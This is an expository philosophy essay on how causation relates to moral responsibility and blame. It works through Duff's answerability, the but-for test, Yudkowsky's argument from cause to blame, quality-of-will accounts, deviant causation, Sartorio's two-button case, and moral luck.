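# Causation, moral responsibility and blame

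## What do "cause", "responsible" and "to blame" mean?

In moral philosophy, a person is morally responsible for an outcome when they are related to it in a way that can make it fitting to blame them, praise them or demand an answer from them. Causing the outcome is usually part of that relation but seldom all of it. In everyday speech, people conflate causing an outcome with being responsible for it, because "who did it?" and "whose fault was it?" often have the same answer. The thought that a harm would never have happened without a certain person also strongly influences whether people blame them.

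In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, Duff (2009) imagines a neighbour who has driven into a woman's parked car and explains that this was the only way to avoid a small boy who had run into the road. The damage has several causes. The neighbour turned the wheel, the boy ran out, and the woman had parked in that spot. If any one of these things had not happened, the car would be intact. So "who caused it?" has at least three true answers, but "who is to blame?" may have none, because the neighbour did the right thing, the boy is too young to know better, and the woman only parked outside her own house. If there had been no boy and the neighbour had driven into the car out of revenge, he would clearly be to blame, even though the dent might look the same.

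Sartorio (2003), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, used "the causal question" for the question of when one thing is a cause of another, and "the moral question" for the question of when someone is morally responsible for something. Every argument from cause to blame raises the issue of whether an answer to the causal question can ever settle the moral one.

### Senses of "responsible"

Part of the confusion arises because "responsible" has several meanings. Suppose a child is late for school because a short circuit knocked out the signals on the underground line. The parent can call the short circuit responsible for the delay, meaning only that it caused the delay. The parent was responsible for getting the child there on time, meaning that this was the parent's job. Yet the parent can fairly deny being responsible for the child's lateness, meaning that the parent is not answerable for it. These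 claims are consistent, because a short circuit can cause a delay without having duties or being answerable to anyone, and a person's duty can go unfulfilled without that person being answerable for it.

Linguists have a rough test for whether a word has two meanings. They use it once in both senses and check whether the sentence sounds odd, as "she left in a taxi and a temper" does. "He was responsible for the morning school run and for the child's lateness" sounds somewhat odd in the same way, which is some evidence that being responsible for a duty is different from being responsible for an outcome.

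The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point with a story about a ship's captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* retells. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, which Hart called role-responsibility. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. Hart also listed capacity-responsibility, which people have if their minds are sound enough for others to hold them to account at all, and liability-responsibility, which concerns who must bear punishment or pay.

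Moral responsibility requires certain capacities, which are easy to overlook because most adults have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* uses the example of a very young child, who can cause an outcome as surely as anyone but lacks these capacities. Gary Watson, writing about an essay by P. F. Strawson, called the child's case an exemption, as distinct from an excuse, which applies to an adult who has the capacities but was blameless on one occasion.

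Some philosophers divide moral responsibility further. Watson distinguishes attributability, where conduct reflects what a person values, from accountability, where others may make demands on the person and respond adversely if they are not met. David Shoemaker adds answerability, which concerns the person's judgement about reasons. The disagreement matters less for responsibility for outcomes than it may seem to. A man who carelessly breaks his friend's arm may owe her an explanation, an apology and the cost of treatment. The same relation between him and the injury can help to ground all three obligations, even if each has its own further conditions.

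### Responsible, blameworthy and liable

Duff divides holding someone responsible into two stages, the first of which is answerability. The owner of the car treats the damage as something the neighbour did and expects him to explain it. Even before she knows whether he was at fault, she could criticise him for walking off with a shrug. He might deny that it was his doing by saying that Jones was driving, or that an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel. He might admit that he did it and justify it by pointing to the boy. Or he might admit that he hit her car without good reason but offer an excuse, such as that his steering failed despite conscientious maintenance.

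A justification and an excuse both admit responsibility but avert blame, while only the denial rejects responsibility. If the neighbour's explanation fails, the owner can blame him. It might fail because he swerved for a snail, or because the steering did fail but he had not had it checked. Duff describes answerability as creating a presumption of blame, which the neighbour can defeat.

To be blameworthy is to deserve blame. Blameworthiness requires a fault as well as responsibility, and it comes in degrees. The neighbour who saves the boy is responsible for the dent but not blameworthy for it. People can also be responsible for outcomes that aren't bad. Someone who raises a hand is responsible for where the hand now is, but nobody would praise or blame them for it.

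Duff calls the second stage "liability" and counts openness to blame under it. It is more convenient to use the word more narrowly, to mean being open to a burden, such as compensation or punishment, because of what one did. Some lawyers treat "responsibility" and "liability" as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours treating legal responsibility as a condition of liability, so that a person can be responsible but owe nothing. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* makes a similar point about morality, that being responsible for an outcome does not entail a duty to compensate the people it harmed.

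In English criminal law, liability does not always match blameworthiness. Under a 1964 drugs statute, a person who reasonably believed that a packet held baking powder was guilty of possession if it held a scheduled drug. Duff thinks it unjust to punish someone without fault in this way, because a conviction condemns the person as well as imposing a burden. Conversely, a guest who carelessly breaks a host's vase may well deserve blame, but is not guilty of criminal damage unless he meant to cause damage or realised that he might. Duff also notes that morality is in one respect stricter than the usual criminal trial. A prosecutor must normally prove a guilty state of mind before the accused has anything to answer for, whereas someone who walks off with another person's umbrella owes an explanation even if they took it by innocent mistake.

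### Three conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that most analyses of responsibility share:

- a causal connection between the person and the outcome;
- knowledge of the possible consequences, and the ability to consider them;
- freedom to choose the act, so that outside forces did not wholly determine it.

Sartorio connects causation and responsibility with a principle. If an agent is responsible for one thing, that thing causes another, and the agent meets the relevant conditions on knowledge, then the agent is responsible for the second thing too. A person's responsibility for their own act therefore extends to its results, as far as they were aware of those results or could have foreseen them. Meeting these conditions is sufficient for responsibility for an outcome, but there may be other ways to be responsible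 for it, so the principle does not by itself prove that blame requires causation.

The vase example shows what control and knowledge each add. Suppose the guest is walking down the hall when a child rushes past and knocks him into the vase. His body played a part in the breakage, but he had no control over his stumble. Or suppose he opens a door in the ordinary way and it breaks the vase, which someone has just put behind it. He controlled what he did, but he didn't know the vase was there, and nobody could have expected him to. In both cases, Duff treats him as partly causally responsible for the breakage but not morally responsible.

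Some philosophers think an agent controls an action only if the agent could have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require that the agent guide the action through a psychological process that is the agent's own and responds to reasons. A person acting under hypnosis fails their test, because no reason to act otherwise would have changed what the person did.

A person does not always need to have control at the moment of harm to be responsible for it. A drunk man may have little control over his movements and still be responsible for what he breaks, if he freely got drunk. Philosophers call this tracing, because responsibility for the later conduct is traced to an earlier act that did meet the conditions. Similarly, the driver who neglected his steering could not have avoided the car once the steering failed, but he could have had the steering repaired beforehand.

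Fernando Rudy-Hiller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, illustrates the role of awareness with a case in which John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John acted freely and caused the injury, but whether he is to blame seems to depend on what he knew about the button, and perhaps on what he should have known.

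Much of the disagreement is about that "ought". On a common view, a person can be responsible for a consequence he failed to foresee if he could and should have foreseen it, which is why a driver who was not paying attention can be at fault. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman defend a stricter view, on which ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from a wrong the person knowingly committed. Their view would excuse many ordinary wrongdoers. It also applies to ignorance of right and wrong, so a slaveowner who sincerely thought slavery permissible would be blameworthy only if he had knowingly done wrong in forming or keeping that belief.

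### Dependence and the but-for test

The causal condition needs an account of what it is to cause something. Much of the discussion starts from counterfactual dependence. An outcome counterfactually depends on an act if the outcome would not have happened without the act. David Hume stated a version of this in 1748 but did little to develop it. David Lewis built a theory on it in 1973, starting from the idea that a cause makes a difference to what happens.

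To judge whether the damage to the car depended on the neighbour's steering, Lewis would compare the actual world with possible worlds in which the neighbour does not turn the wheel. The damage depended on his steering if, among these worlds, one where the car is undamaged is closer to the actual world than any where it is damaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out two restrictions that prevent false positives, one of which is that the two events must be distinct, with neither forming part of the other. For example, nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", but saying it does not cause saying it loudly.

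The other restriction is that Lewis holds the past fixed up to about the time of the event in question. Suppose that the boy's dash into the road makes a bystander shout, and that the neighbour never hears the shout. If the bystander had not shouted, the boy would still have been in the road and the neighbour would still have hit the car, so the damage did not depend on the shout. Without the restriction, someone could argue that it did, because if there had been no shout, there would have been no boy in the road, and so no swerve and no damage.

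Under the but-for test, an act is a cause only if the outcome depended counterfactually on it. The court asks whether the victim would have suffered the harm as she did but for the defendant's action. Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation in the Law*, describes this as by far the dominant explicit test for "cause in fact" in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs). He traces its appeal to an interest in whether a person made a difference to how things went. That interest is reasonable, but a great many acts pass the test, including both the neighbour's turn of the wheel and the owner's decision to park outside her house. Courts therefore also require proximate cause, which they define less crisply, using phrases such as "not too remote" and "foreseeable".

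Lewis held that dependence between actual events is enough for causation but not necessary for it, so he did not accept the but-for test as a full account of causation.

### Three assassins' cases

"They both caused it" can describe either joint causation or overdetermination. In joint causation, several acts bring about an outcome together, and none would have been enough alone. In overdetermination, two or more acts each bring about the outcome, and each would have been enough alone. Three cases illustrate the difference. The first has a single assassin and serves as a baseline. The other two add a second assassin and follow a pair of cases from Bernstein (2017), in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*.

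- *One Assassin*: A shoots V. One bullet is enough to kill V, and V dies.
- *Two Assassins*: A and B, each unaware of the other, shoot V, and their bullets strike at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have been enough. V dies.
- *Two Assassins (Hardy Victim)*: A and B, each unaware of the other, shoot V, and their bullets strike at the same moment. V is unusually hardy, though neither assassin knows it, and only two bullets together can kill him. V dies.

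*Two Assassins* is a case of overdetermination, because if either assassin had not fired, the other's bullet would still have killed V. The version with the hardy victim is a case of joint causation, because V would have survived if either assassin had not fired.

Philosophers disagree about whether A's share of responsibility for the death differs between these cases. To isolate that question, Bernstein treats the assassins as alike in their intentions, duties and expectations. In each case, A sets out to kill V on his own and doesn't know about B or how many bullets V can survive.

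## Is it enough for blame that a person's decision caused the harm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free will: The Answer* (1997), posted to an email discussion list on 30 January of that year, gives a short argument from cause to blame that uses little more than the but-for test. It responds to a familiar worry about determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The worry is that if determinism is true, a person's actions were settled long before the person thought about them, so nothing the person does is their fault.

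Yudkowsky numbers his steps differently, but the part that leads to blame comes to this:

1. When people say that A caused B, they mean that B would not have been there without A, and that doing A is a way to get B.
2. Without a person's thoughts, the person would not have acted as they did.
3. So the person's thoughts caused the act.
4. A person's thoughts are not something separate from the person, so the person caused the act.
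5. So there is no moral problem with blaming the person for the act.

None of these steps depends on whether determinism is true. Even in a deterministic world, the person weighs the options and reaches a decision, and the act comes from that decision. Yudkowsky thought determinism seems to remove fault only because people picture the outcome as already written in a "Book of God", with something forcing their thoughts to match it. If that were so, the book would be the source of the misdeed. Omega (1997), a reader who replied the same day, objected that the person's thoughts would be predetermined too, and called the reasoning a tautology.

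Yudkowsky offers step 1 as a claim about how people think, not about what causation is, but even that claim has exceptions. In *Two Assassins*, V's death does not depend on either shot, yet most people would call both shots causes. The argument also has a more serious gap, which remains even when the harm clearly depends on the decision.

The argument has a gap between step 4, which answers what Sartorio calls the causal question, and step 5, which answers the moral one. Blame does not appear in the first four steps, so the argument needs another premise, such as "it is fair to blame people for whatever their thoughts caused". With that premise, the argument also applies to any harm that would not have happened without the act.

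Yudkowsky's "no moral problem" may mean only that determinism doesn't raise one. He would then be answering a single defence, that of the wrongdoer who blames determinism. In Duff's terms, this wrongdoer is denying responsibility, and if the denial fails, he can still offer a justification or an excuse. This modest version of the argument is fairly persuasive, but the stronger version, on which causing a harm is enough for blame, is not.

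### Causes without blame

A faulty wire can start a fire that destroys a house, but it makes no sense to resent the wire. Since wires have no thoughts, this is a counterexample only to the crude idea that whatever causes a harm is to blame for it. Yudkowsky's argument needs counterexamples that involve people, and these are easy to find.

A woman decides to take her dog round the park on a bright day, and lightning kills the dog. She chose freely, and if she had chosen to stay at home, the dog would be alive. But she could not reasonably have foreseen that the walk would be fatal, so she isn't to blame for the death. If she had set out in a thunderstorm, it would be enough for blame that she knew, or should have known, that she was exposing the dog to a serious risk from lightning, even if she didn't foresee that particular bolt.

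*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) presents a formal model that separates responsibility from blame. One example is a doctor whose patient dies because a drug has a side effect on people with high blood pressure. In the model, the doctor's degree of responsibility is 1, the maximum, because the death depended on the treatment. His degree of blame is the degree of responsibility he could expect to have, given what he believed before he acted. It is 1/20 if he thought there was a one in twenty chance that the drug would kill this patient, and 0 if the possibility never occurred to him.

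Whether a degree of blame of 0 is fair depends on why the doctor didn't know about the side effect. If nobody had yet discovered it, he could not have known, and he seems blameless. If the medical literature documented it well, a lawyer could argue that he should have known and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high relative to what he should have known. Chockler and Halpern can calculate the degree of blame from either set of beliefs, but they leave it to the lawyer to argue in court which set to use.

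In another example, adapted from Shafer, a child pokes a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but on reasonable assumptions about what he believed, his degree of blame is 0. In the model, his case is like that of the doctor who had never heard of the side effect. But in Watson's terms, the doctor has an excuse, which he would lose if he had read about the side effect, whereas the child might be exempt even if someone had told him that guns kill people.

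The compulsive thief is a harder case for Yudkowsky's argument, because the thief's thoughts clearly cause the theft. A man with an irresistible urge to steal takes someone's watch. Without the urge he would not have taken it, and he knows that the owner will lose it. The first four steps all apply to him. But if the urge really was irresistible, he had no control over whether he took the watch, and it seems wrong to blame him as one would blame an ordinary thief. (Many actual compulsions are probably weaker than this, in which case he may deserve some blame.)

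In a later essay, *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that his choice feels free when he believes he could carry out any of several actions, does not yet know which he will choose, and is judging their consequences by his emotions and morals. He adds that this condition can fail, for example if he is in jail or if his emotions and morals do not determine his actions in the usual way. A compulsive thief may well fail it. If so, an ordinary thief is to blame partly because of how his thoughts led to the theft, and not simply because they did.

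Even causation, knowledge and control together are not enough for blame. The neighbour who swerved to avoid the boy met all three conditions, but he did the right thing. Chockler and Halpern accept that their measure has this limit. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible, and partly to blame in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they say a moral judgement of the bombings would also have to consider his alternatives and what they would have led to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat causation as one ingredient in judgements of moral responsibility, along with intention and a degree of blameworthiness.

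### Too many causes

Another objection to the missing premise is that it applies to far too many people. Suppose a man robs a woman on her way home from work. The robbery would not have happened without his decision, but it also would not have happened if his parents had decided not to have children. It might not have happened if they had brought him up differently, if the council had kept the street lights on, or if society had offered him a better way to make a living. And it would not have happened if the woman had taken the longer route home. If a person is to blame for any harm that would not have happened without their decision, then all these people, including the woman, are to blame for the robbery.

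This proliferation objection leaves open whether the robber is to blame. It shows that if he is and she isn't, the reason must be something true of him and not of her. The reason can't be that the robbery depended on his decision, because it also depended on hers.

Yudkowsky considers a related challenge in his 2008 essay, using a good deed as his example. Someone runs into a burning orphanage and rescues a toddler, but would not have done so if their parents had not taught them to help others. Yudkowsky argues that this does not mean the parents made the decision, partly because no event has a single true cause. He points out that any large asteroid could have saved President Kennedy by hitting Lee Harvey Oswald in time.

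This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the parents' influence means the decision was not really the rescuer's. Whether such influence can reduce a wrongdoer's share of the blame is a separate question. But the reply strengthens the proliferation objection. If the assassination depended on the path of every large asteroid, there is nothing special about being one of the things it depended on.

### Caring too little

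A better version of the argument is more specific about what must cause the harm. It draws on P. F. Strawson's idea that people resent one another for the attitudes they show, such as ill will, indifference or a lack of concern. Quality of will is how much a person cares, in acting, about what morally matters. Gunnar Björnsson proposed that a person is blameworthy for an action, omission or outcome if their poor quality of will at some time explains it in the right way. *You Just Didn't Care Enough* (Gunnemyr and Touborg, 2023) develops this proposal into a detailed definition.

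The proposal deals with most of the cases above. The dog walker may care about her dog as much as she should. The neighbour dented the car because he cared about the boy, not because he cared too little about the car's owner. The woman who took the shorter route home did not fail to care about anyone. The robber failed to care about her, and he robbed her because of it. If his parents neglected him out of indifference, they may also be to blame for something, but because they cared so little, not just because he would not exist without them.

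Causing a harm while having a bad attitude is not enough for blame if the attitude does not explain the harm. Suppose a doctor despises a patient but treats him impeccably, and the patient dies from a reaction to the treatment that nobody could have predicted. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor's contempt does not explain it, since a doctor who cared about the patient would have given him the same treatment.

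The proposal fits the compulsive thief less well. If he cares a good deal about the owner of the watch and takes it anyway, he did not take it because he cared too little. But it is harder to say what the proposal implies if he is callous as well as compulsive. Gunnemyr and Touborg presuppose that the people in their cases are agents at the relevant time. They set aside people who are insane or under the influence of drugs, noting that such people may be exempt from the requirement to care. So they still rely on some account of who has the capacities for responsibility.

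On the other hand, Gunnemyr and Touborg's definition covers some cases in which nobody decided to do anything wrong. Someone who unintentionally forgets their best friend's birthday because they don't care enough is blameworthy for forgetting it. Philosophers who think that blame requires voluntary control, such as Fischer and Ravizza, would have to trace the blame back to an earlier choice, such as not putting the date in a calendar. Gunnemyr and Touborg think the lack of care is enough if it explains the forgetting.

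Their main example is Suzy, who intensely dislikes an elderly couple. Walking past their house, she has the idea of upsetting them by breaking a window. She picks out a stone and throws it, enjoys the sound of breaking glass and walks on. On their definition, a person is blameworthy for X happening rather than some alternative, X′, if and only if there are a Y and a Y′ such that:

- X is worse than X′, at least partly because Y is worse than Y′;
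- at some time, the person had a poor quality of will in relation to Y versus Y′, and this caused X to happen rather than X′.

In Suzy's case, X is the window breaking and X′ is the window staying intact. Y is the couple getting upset and Y′ is the couple not getting upset. A broken window is worse than an intact one, partly because it upsets the couple, so the first condition holds.

The second condition is that the person's poor quality of will caused the harm. Just before she throws the stone, Suzy cares too little about whether the couple get upset, and in fact wants to upset them. Gunnemyr and Touborg require a process connecting this attitude to the broken window, and there is one, which runs through her decision, her throw and the flight of the stone. They also require the attitude to have made a difference. If Suzy had cared about the couple's feelings as much as morality requires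 at a minimum, she would have walked past and the window would not have broken. Their test for making a difference is weaker than the but-for test, so that it can handle cases where someone else would have broken the window anyway. Both conditions hold, so Suzy is blameworthy for breaking the window.

The definition compares X with an alternative because people can be to blame for outcomes that aren't bad in themselves. In one example, Sally and Bob are making chili, and Sally leaves out some of the ingredients while looking at her phone. The chili is still tasty, but it would have been better if she had paid attention, and Gunnemyr and Touborg think she is blameworthy for that.

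The definition mentions Y and Y′ because Suzy may care too little about some things but enough about others. Suppose the husband is so upset about the window that he has a heart attack and dies. His wife has a nervous breakdown and never fully recovers, and their daughter gives up a promising artistic career in Australia to look after her. None of this would have happened if Suzy had not wanted to upset the couple, but she wanted nothing worse than that and would be horrified to learn of the rest. Gunnemyr and Touborg conclude that she is blameworthy for breaking the window and upsetting the couple, but not for the death, the breakdown or the lost career, because she cared too little about the couple's feelings but enough about their lives.

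People can accept the definition and still disagree about how much care Suzy owed the couple. Some will think this conclusion lets her off too lightly. They might say that anyone who really cared about the lives of frail people would not throw stones at their windows.

### Harm by a strange route

Sometimes a person tries to cause a harm and does cause it, but by such a strange route that it seems wrong to blame them for it. Philosophers call this deviant causation. In *Moral Luck and Deviant Causation*, Bernstein imagines an assassin who shoots at a man and misses. The noise startles a sleeping cassowary, a large flightless bird, which mauls the man to death. The man would have lived if the assassin had not fired. Yet according to Bernstein, the prevailing intuition is that the assassin is to blame for trying to kill him but not for his death.

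This is why Björnsson's proposal needs the words "in the right way". Without a restriction like this, Gunnemyr and Touborg's definition would make the assassin blameworthy for the death. The man's death is worse than his survival, and the assassin cared far too little about which would happen. That lack of care led to the shot, which woke the bird, which killed the man. The assassin would not have fired with even minimal concern for the man's life. The assassin also cannot claim, as Suzy can about the heart attack, to have wanted nothing so serious. Gunnemyr and Touborg acknowledge in a note that their definition must at least require the poor quality of will to be a nondeviant cause, but they set the problem aside because deviant causation is a difficulty for everyone.

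It is hard to say what makes a cause deviant. One suggestion is that a cause is deviant if the harm doesn't come about as the person planned. In another of Bernstein's cases, Galen is driving to buy materials for a poison with which he plans to murder Gillian. He fails to see a pedestrian on a crossing and kills her, and she turns out to be Gillian. He may be to blame for careless driving, but he is not to blame for murdering her as he had planned, so the suggestion gives the right answer. But suppose that Jayantha shoots at Jordan, and the bullet bounces off a rock and kills him. The death didn't come about as planned, but Jayantha still seems blameworthy for it.

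Another suggestion is that the person must have been able to foresee what happened. But anyone who shoots at a man can foresee that the man may die. Although the assassin could not foresee the cassowary, hardly anyone foresees in full detail how their plans will work out, and Jayantha probably didn't foresee the rock either.

Requiring that the victim die in the manner intended does not help either. Becky shoots at a man and misses. Her shot wakes Bill, whom a different agency has sent to kill the same man, and Bill shoots him dead. The victim dies of a gunshot, as Becky intended, but the way her shot led to his death is still strange. Bernstein calls the prospects for a principled distinction between deviant and nondeviant causation bleak.

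Bernstein also thinks that intuitions about deviant causes are in tension with intuitions about luck. Two drunk drivers leave a bar. One gets home safely and the other kills a pedestrian. Most people hold the second driver fully responsible for the death, though it was bad luck that anyone was in the road. The assassin was unlucky too, or at least did not control how the death came about, but in that case luck seems to reduce responsibility. Bernstein considers several explanations for the difference and finds none satisfactory.

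Björnsson requires poor quality of will to explain the outcome in a normal way, and he connects this with what caring is for. People who care about something look out for threats to it and try to prevent them. When they care too little, a harm that proper care would normally prevent is a lesson in why they should have cared more. Jordan's death is a lesson of this kind, because a bullet bouncing off a rock is one of the ordinary dangers of shooting at people, while an attack by a startled cassowary is not. This seems to be on the right track, but Björnsson does not say in general when an outcome provides such a lesson, so his view leaves some cases in between undecided.

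### How much care is enough?

Even if philosophers found a way to separate normal causes from deviant ones, blame would not rest on causal explanation alone. Blaming Suzy means judging that her quality of will was poor, which is to say that she cared less about the couple than she should have. A complete causal explanation of the broken window would include how little she cared about them, but not how much she ought to have cared.

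Suppose a farmer kills a healthy hen for dinner. Two visitors agree on all the facts, including that he killed it in the ordinary way and that it would be alive if he had cared more about its life than about his meal. One visitor thinks he is to blame for the hen's death, and the other thinks he has done nothing wrong. They disagree about how much a person should care about a hen, so more information about what caused its death would not settle the question.

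Gunnemyr and Touborg use a moral standard even when they ask what caused what. To test whether a person's attitude made a difference, they compare it with the minimum that morality requires of that person. If they compared it with a saint's attitude instead, many people who had done everything required of them would count as having caused harm by caring too little.

They also mention a woman called Selma, whose flowers die because nobody waters them. The flowers would have lived if the queen of Sweden had watered them, but Selma has no connection with the queen, and it would be absurd to blame her. Now suppose that Selma's neighbour had promised to water them and didn't bother. The queen and the neighbour may have cared equally little about the flowers, and either of them could have saved them with a watering can. The neighbour is to blame because of the promise. (Expectations like this one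 also influence whom people describe as a cause in the first place, which complicates any attempt to establish the causes first and the blame afterwards.)

A defender of a purely causal view could reply that the standard is part of the explanation, because "The window broke because Suzy cared too little" is a causal explanation that includes her fault. This is an advantage of the quality-of-will view over Yudkowsky's argument, in which the causes are a person's thoughts in general, good or bad. But the explanation assumes that Suzy cared too little and gives no reason to think so. Convincing someone who doubted it would take a moral argument about what she owed the couple. Similarly, a court can learn from the evidence what the doctor knew about the drug, but it also needs a view about what doctors ought to know.

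## Can someone be to blame without having caused the harm?

Causing a harm is not enough for blame, but it may be necessary. Suppose a man and a sniper fire at the man's enemy at the same moment, and only the sniper's bullet hits its target. The man is to blame for trying to kill his enemy, but it seems wrong to blame him for the death. The obvious explanation is that he didn't cause it. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, agrees that he isn't to blame for the death but rejects this explanation. She argues that people can be responsible for an outcome even if nothing they did or failed to do caused it.

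Liability without causation is not unusual in law. Faroldi (2014) points out in *Responsibility Regardless of Causation* that an employer can be liable for what an employee did. But the employer may have done nothing wrong, so this liability may not involve the moral responsibility that Sartorio is concerned with.

### Two buttons

In Sartorio's main case, a dangerous chemical has leaked at a plant and will explode unless two people, here called Anna and Ben, each press a button in separate rooms at the same moment. Their job is to prevent accidents, and both know what to do, but they have no time to contact each other. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the chemical explodes.

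If Anna had pressed her button, the explosion would still have happened, because Ben didn't press his. The same is true of Ben. So neither failure passes the but-for test. That alone doesn't show that neither was a cause, since Lewis and many others think there can be causation without dependence. Sartorio therefore adds a second case, in which a machine controls the other button. Anna again keeps reading, but this time the machine's button jams. Her argument is:

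1. Anna is responsible for the explosion in the original case.
2. In the case with the jammed button, her failure to press did not cause the explosion.
3. If it did not cause the explosion in that case, it did not cause it in the original case.
4. Nothing else that Anna did or failed to do caused the explosion in the original case.
5. So Anna is responsible for an explosion that she did not cause.

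Step 1 is intuitive, and denying it has an odd result. If Ben's failure means Anna isn't responsible, then Anna's failure means Ben isn't either. Nobody would be responsible for the explosion, even though it happened only because two people behaved badly.

Sartorio supports step 2 by pointing out that pressing the button would have achieved nothing. Anyone who still counts Anna's failure as a cause must also say that a man who ignores a drowning child causes her death, even if sharks he hasn't noticed would have stopped him from reaching her. After all, the child would have lived if he had jumped in and there had been no sharks. Sartorio thinks this reasoning implies that every omission causes everything that follows it, because some further change would always have made the missing act effective.

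Step 3 assumes that it makes no causal difference whether a person or a machine was in the other room. When two rocks hit a window together, we can work out whether the first one helped to break it without knowing whether a person or a catapult threw the second.

### What caused the explosion?

The buttons clearly had something to do with the explosion. Sartorio suggests that the cause was Anna and Ben's joint failure to press both buttons. This failure occurs if at least one of them doesn't press, and the explosion does depend on it.

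Sartorio holds that the joint failure was a cause although neither person's own failure was, even though each of those failures guarantees the joint one. She compares this to a girl who cries because she has just learned that her grandfather is mortal. The girl doesn't know that he died that day. His death guarantees that he was mortal, but his mortality made her cry, not his death.

She then proposes that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it. That cause can be their own act or omission, or something that several people together did or failed to do. Anna and Ben share responsibility for their joint failure, which caused the explosion. The man who fired alongside the sniper is not responsible for the death, because he is not responsible for anything that caused it, including the sniper's shot. On this view, responsibility passes from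 causes to their effects, but a person's own conduct need not be one of the causes.

The proposal also applies to elections. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 30 voted for a bad candidate, 20 voted for a good one, and 50 who would have voted for the good one stayed at home. No single abstention made a difference, but the good candidate would have won with 11 more votes. Each person who stayed at home may be partly responsible for the lack of those 11 votes, and therefore for the result.

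However, the proposal solves only part of the puzzle. The failure to press both buttons caused the explosion in the jammed case too. So Sartorio needs to say, and does say, that Anna is responsible for this failure when Ben ignores his button but not when a machine jams. She leaves the full explanation of this difference to a theory of moral luck, which she doesn't provide.

### Two replies

Moore (2012) rejects step 1 in *Four Friendly Critics*. He holds that when each of two omissions is enough to let a harm happen, neither person is responsible for the harm. On this view, Anna and Ben could be to blame for ignoring their buttons, but not for the explosion.

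Moore's reply is about omissions, but a similar puzzle arises for actions. In *A good cause*, Sartorio (2023) describes a runaway trolley heading for a man who cannot get off the track. Part of the track is broken, so the trolley will derail before it reaches him. Switcher, who wants the man dead, diverts the trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main one further along. At the same moment Reconnecter, who also wants him dead and knows nothing of Switcher, repairs the main track. The man dies.

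The trolley never ran over the repaired stretch, so the repair seems to have played no part in the man's death. But given the repair, Switcher only changed the trolley's route. If neither of them had acted, the man would have lived, and it is hard to believe that nobody is to blame for his death.

A better reply is to reject step 2 and say that Anna's failure caused the explosion in both cases. Her failure was enough on its own for the outcome, just like each shot in *Two Assassins*, and most people would call each shot a cause. Sartorio acknowledges that her failure would probably count as a cause under a regularity theory, on which a cause is roughly whatever suffices for the effect in the circumstances.

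Anyone who gives this reply must also accept that the man on the beach caused the child's death, despite the sharks. The comparison with the assassins is also imperfect, because each bullet entered V's body, but no similar process connects Anna's unpressed button to the explosion. Still, some people will find the reply easier to accept than responsibility without causation.

Both sides can agree that Anna is responsible for the explosion and that it did not depend on what she did. So she can't escape blame by saying that it would have happened anyway, at least when the reason is that Ben was behaving just as badly.

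### To blame for more, or more to blame?

Anna behaves the same way whether Ben ignores the other button or a machine jams. If she is responsible for the explosion only in the first case, the difference is due to luck, which raises the question of whether she also deserves more blame in that case.

This question is an instance of the problem of moral luck, which Khoury's *Moral Luck* describes as a tension between principle and practice. People readily agree that luck can't affect how praiseworthy or blameworthy someone is, but their actual judgements are highly sensitive to it. Luck in how an act turns out is called resultant luck.

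Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, compares two cases using characters from the television series *Killing Eve*. In the first, Villanelle shoots at Eve, intending to kill her, and Eve dies. The second is identical except that the shooter is Oxana, and a chandelier happens to fall in the path of the bullet, so Eve lives. Villanelle seems to be to blame for a death, and Oxana doesn't. Yet it seems unfair that a chandelier should reduce the blame Oxana deserves.

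Michael Zimmerman tries to respect both intuitions by distinguishing the scope of blame, which is the set of things a person is to blame for, from its degree, which is how much blame the person deserves. Villanelle is to blame for more things than Oxana because she is also to blame for Eve's death, but she doesn't deserve more blame. Zimmerman argues that Villanelle directly controlled only what she did in shooting. After she fired, there was "no fresh injection of freedom", so nothing increased her responsibility.

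Zimmerman goes further, because luck also affects who gets the chance to do wrong. Suppose Villanelle and Oxana meet in a bar and bet on who will kill Eve first. Dasha would have joined the bet and killed Eve, but her car breaks down on the way to the bar, and the thought of killing Eve never crosses her mind. Zimmerman's view implies that Dasha is as blameworthy as Villanelle, although there is nothing she is blameworthy for. Tiffany finds this hard to make sense of. His view may also imply that almost everyone is very blameworthy, since most people would probably do terrible things in some circumstances.

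### Does blame depend on solving causal puzzles?

Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, agrees that Eve's death does not increase the blame that Villanelle deserves, but he bases blame on people's actual motives and intentions. Like Strawson, he connects blame with resentment of people's lack of regard for others. Villanelle's malice is a failure of regard, but Eve's death is not, and neither is the fact that Villanelle caused it. Oxana is just as malicious, so she is just as blameworthy. Talbert accepts that Villanelle is to blame for the death, provided this means only that it resulted from the motives that make her blameworthy.

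He supports this with cases in which it is hard to say who caused what. In one, a man is about to cross a desert, and an enemy fills his canteen with a poison that kills by dehydration. A second enemy, who doesn't know about the poison, steals the canteen, and the man dies of thirst. It is unclear whether the thief caused the death, since she took only poison that would have killed him sooner.

Talbert then imagines a slower poison, so that the theft makes the man die slightly earlier than he otherwise would have. This makes it easier to call the thief the cause of his death. But it would be odd if the resentment she deserved depended on which poison somebody else had chosen.

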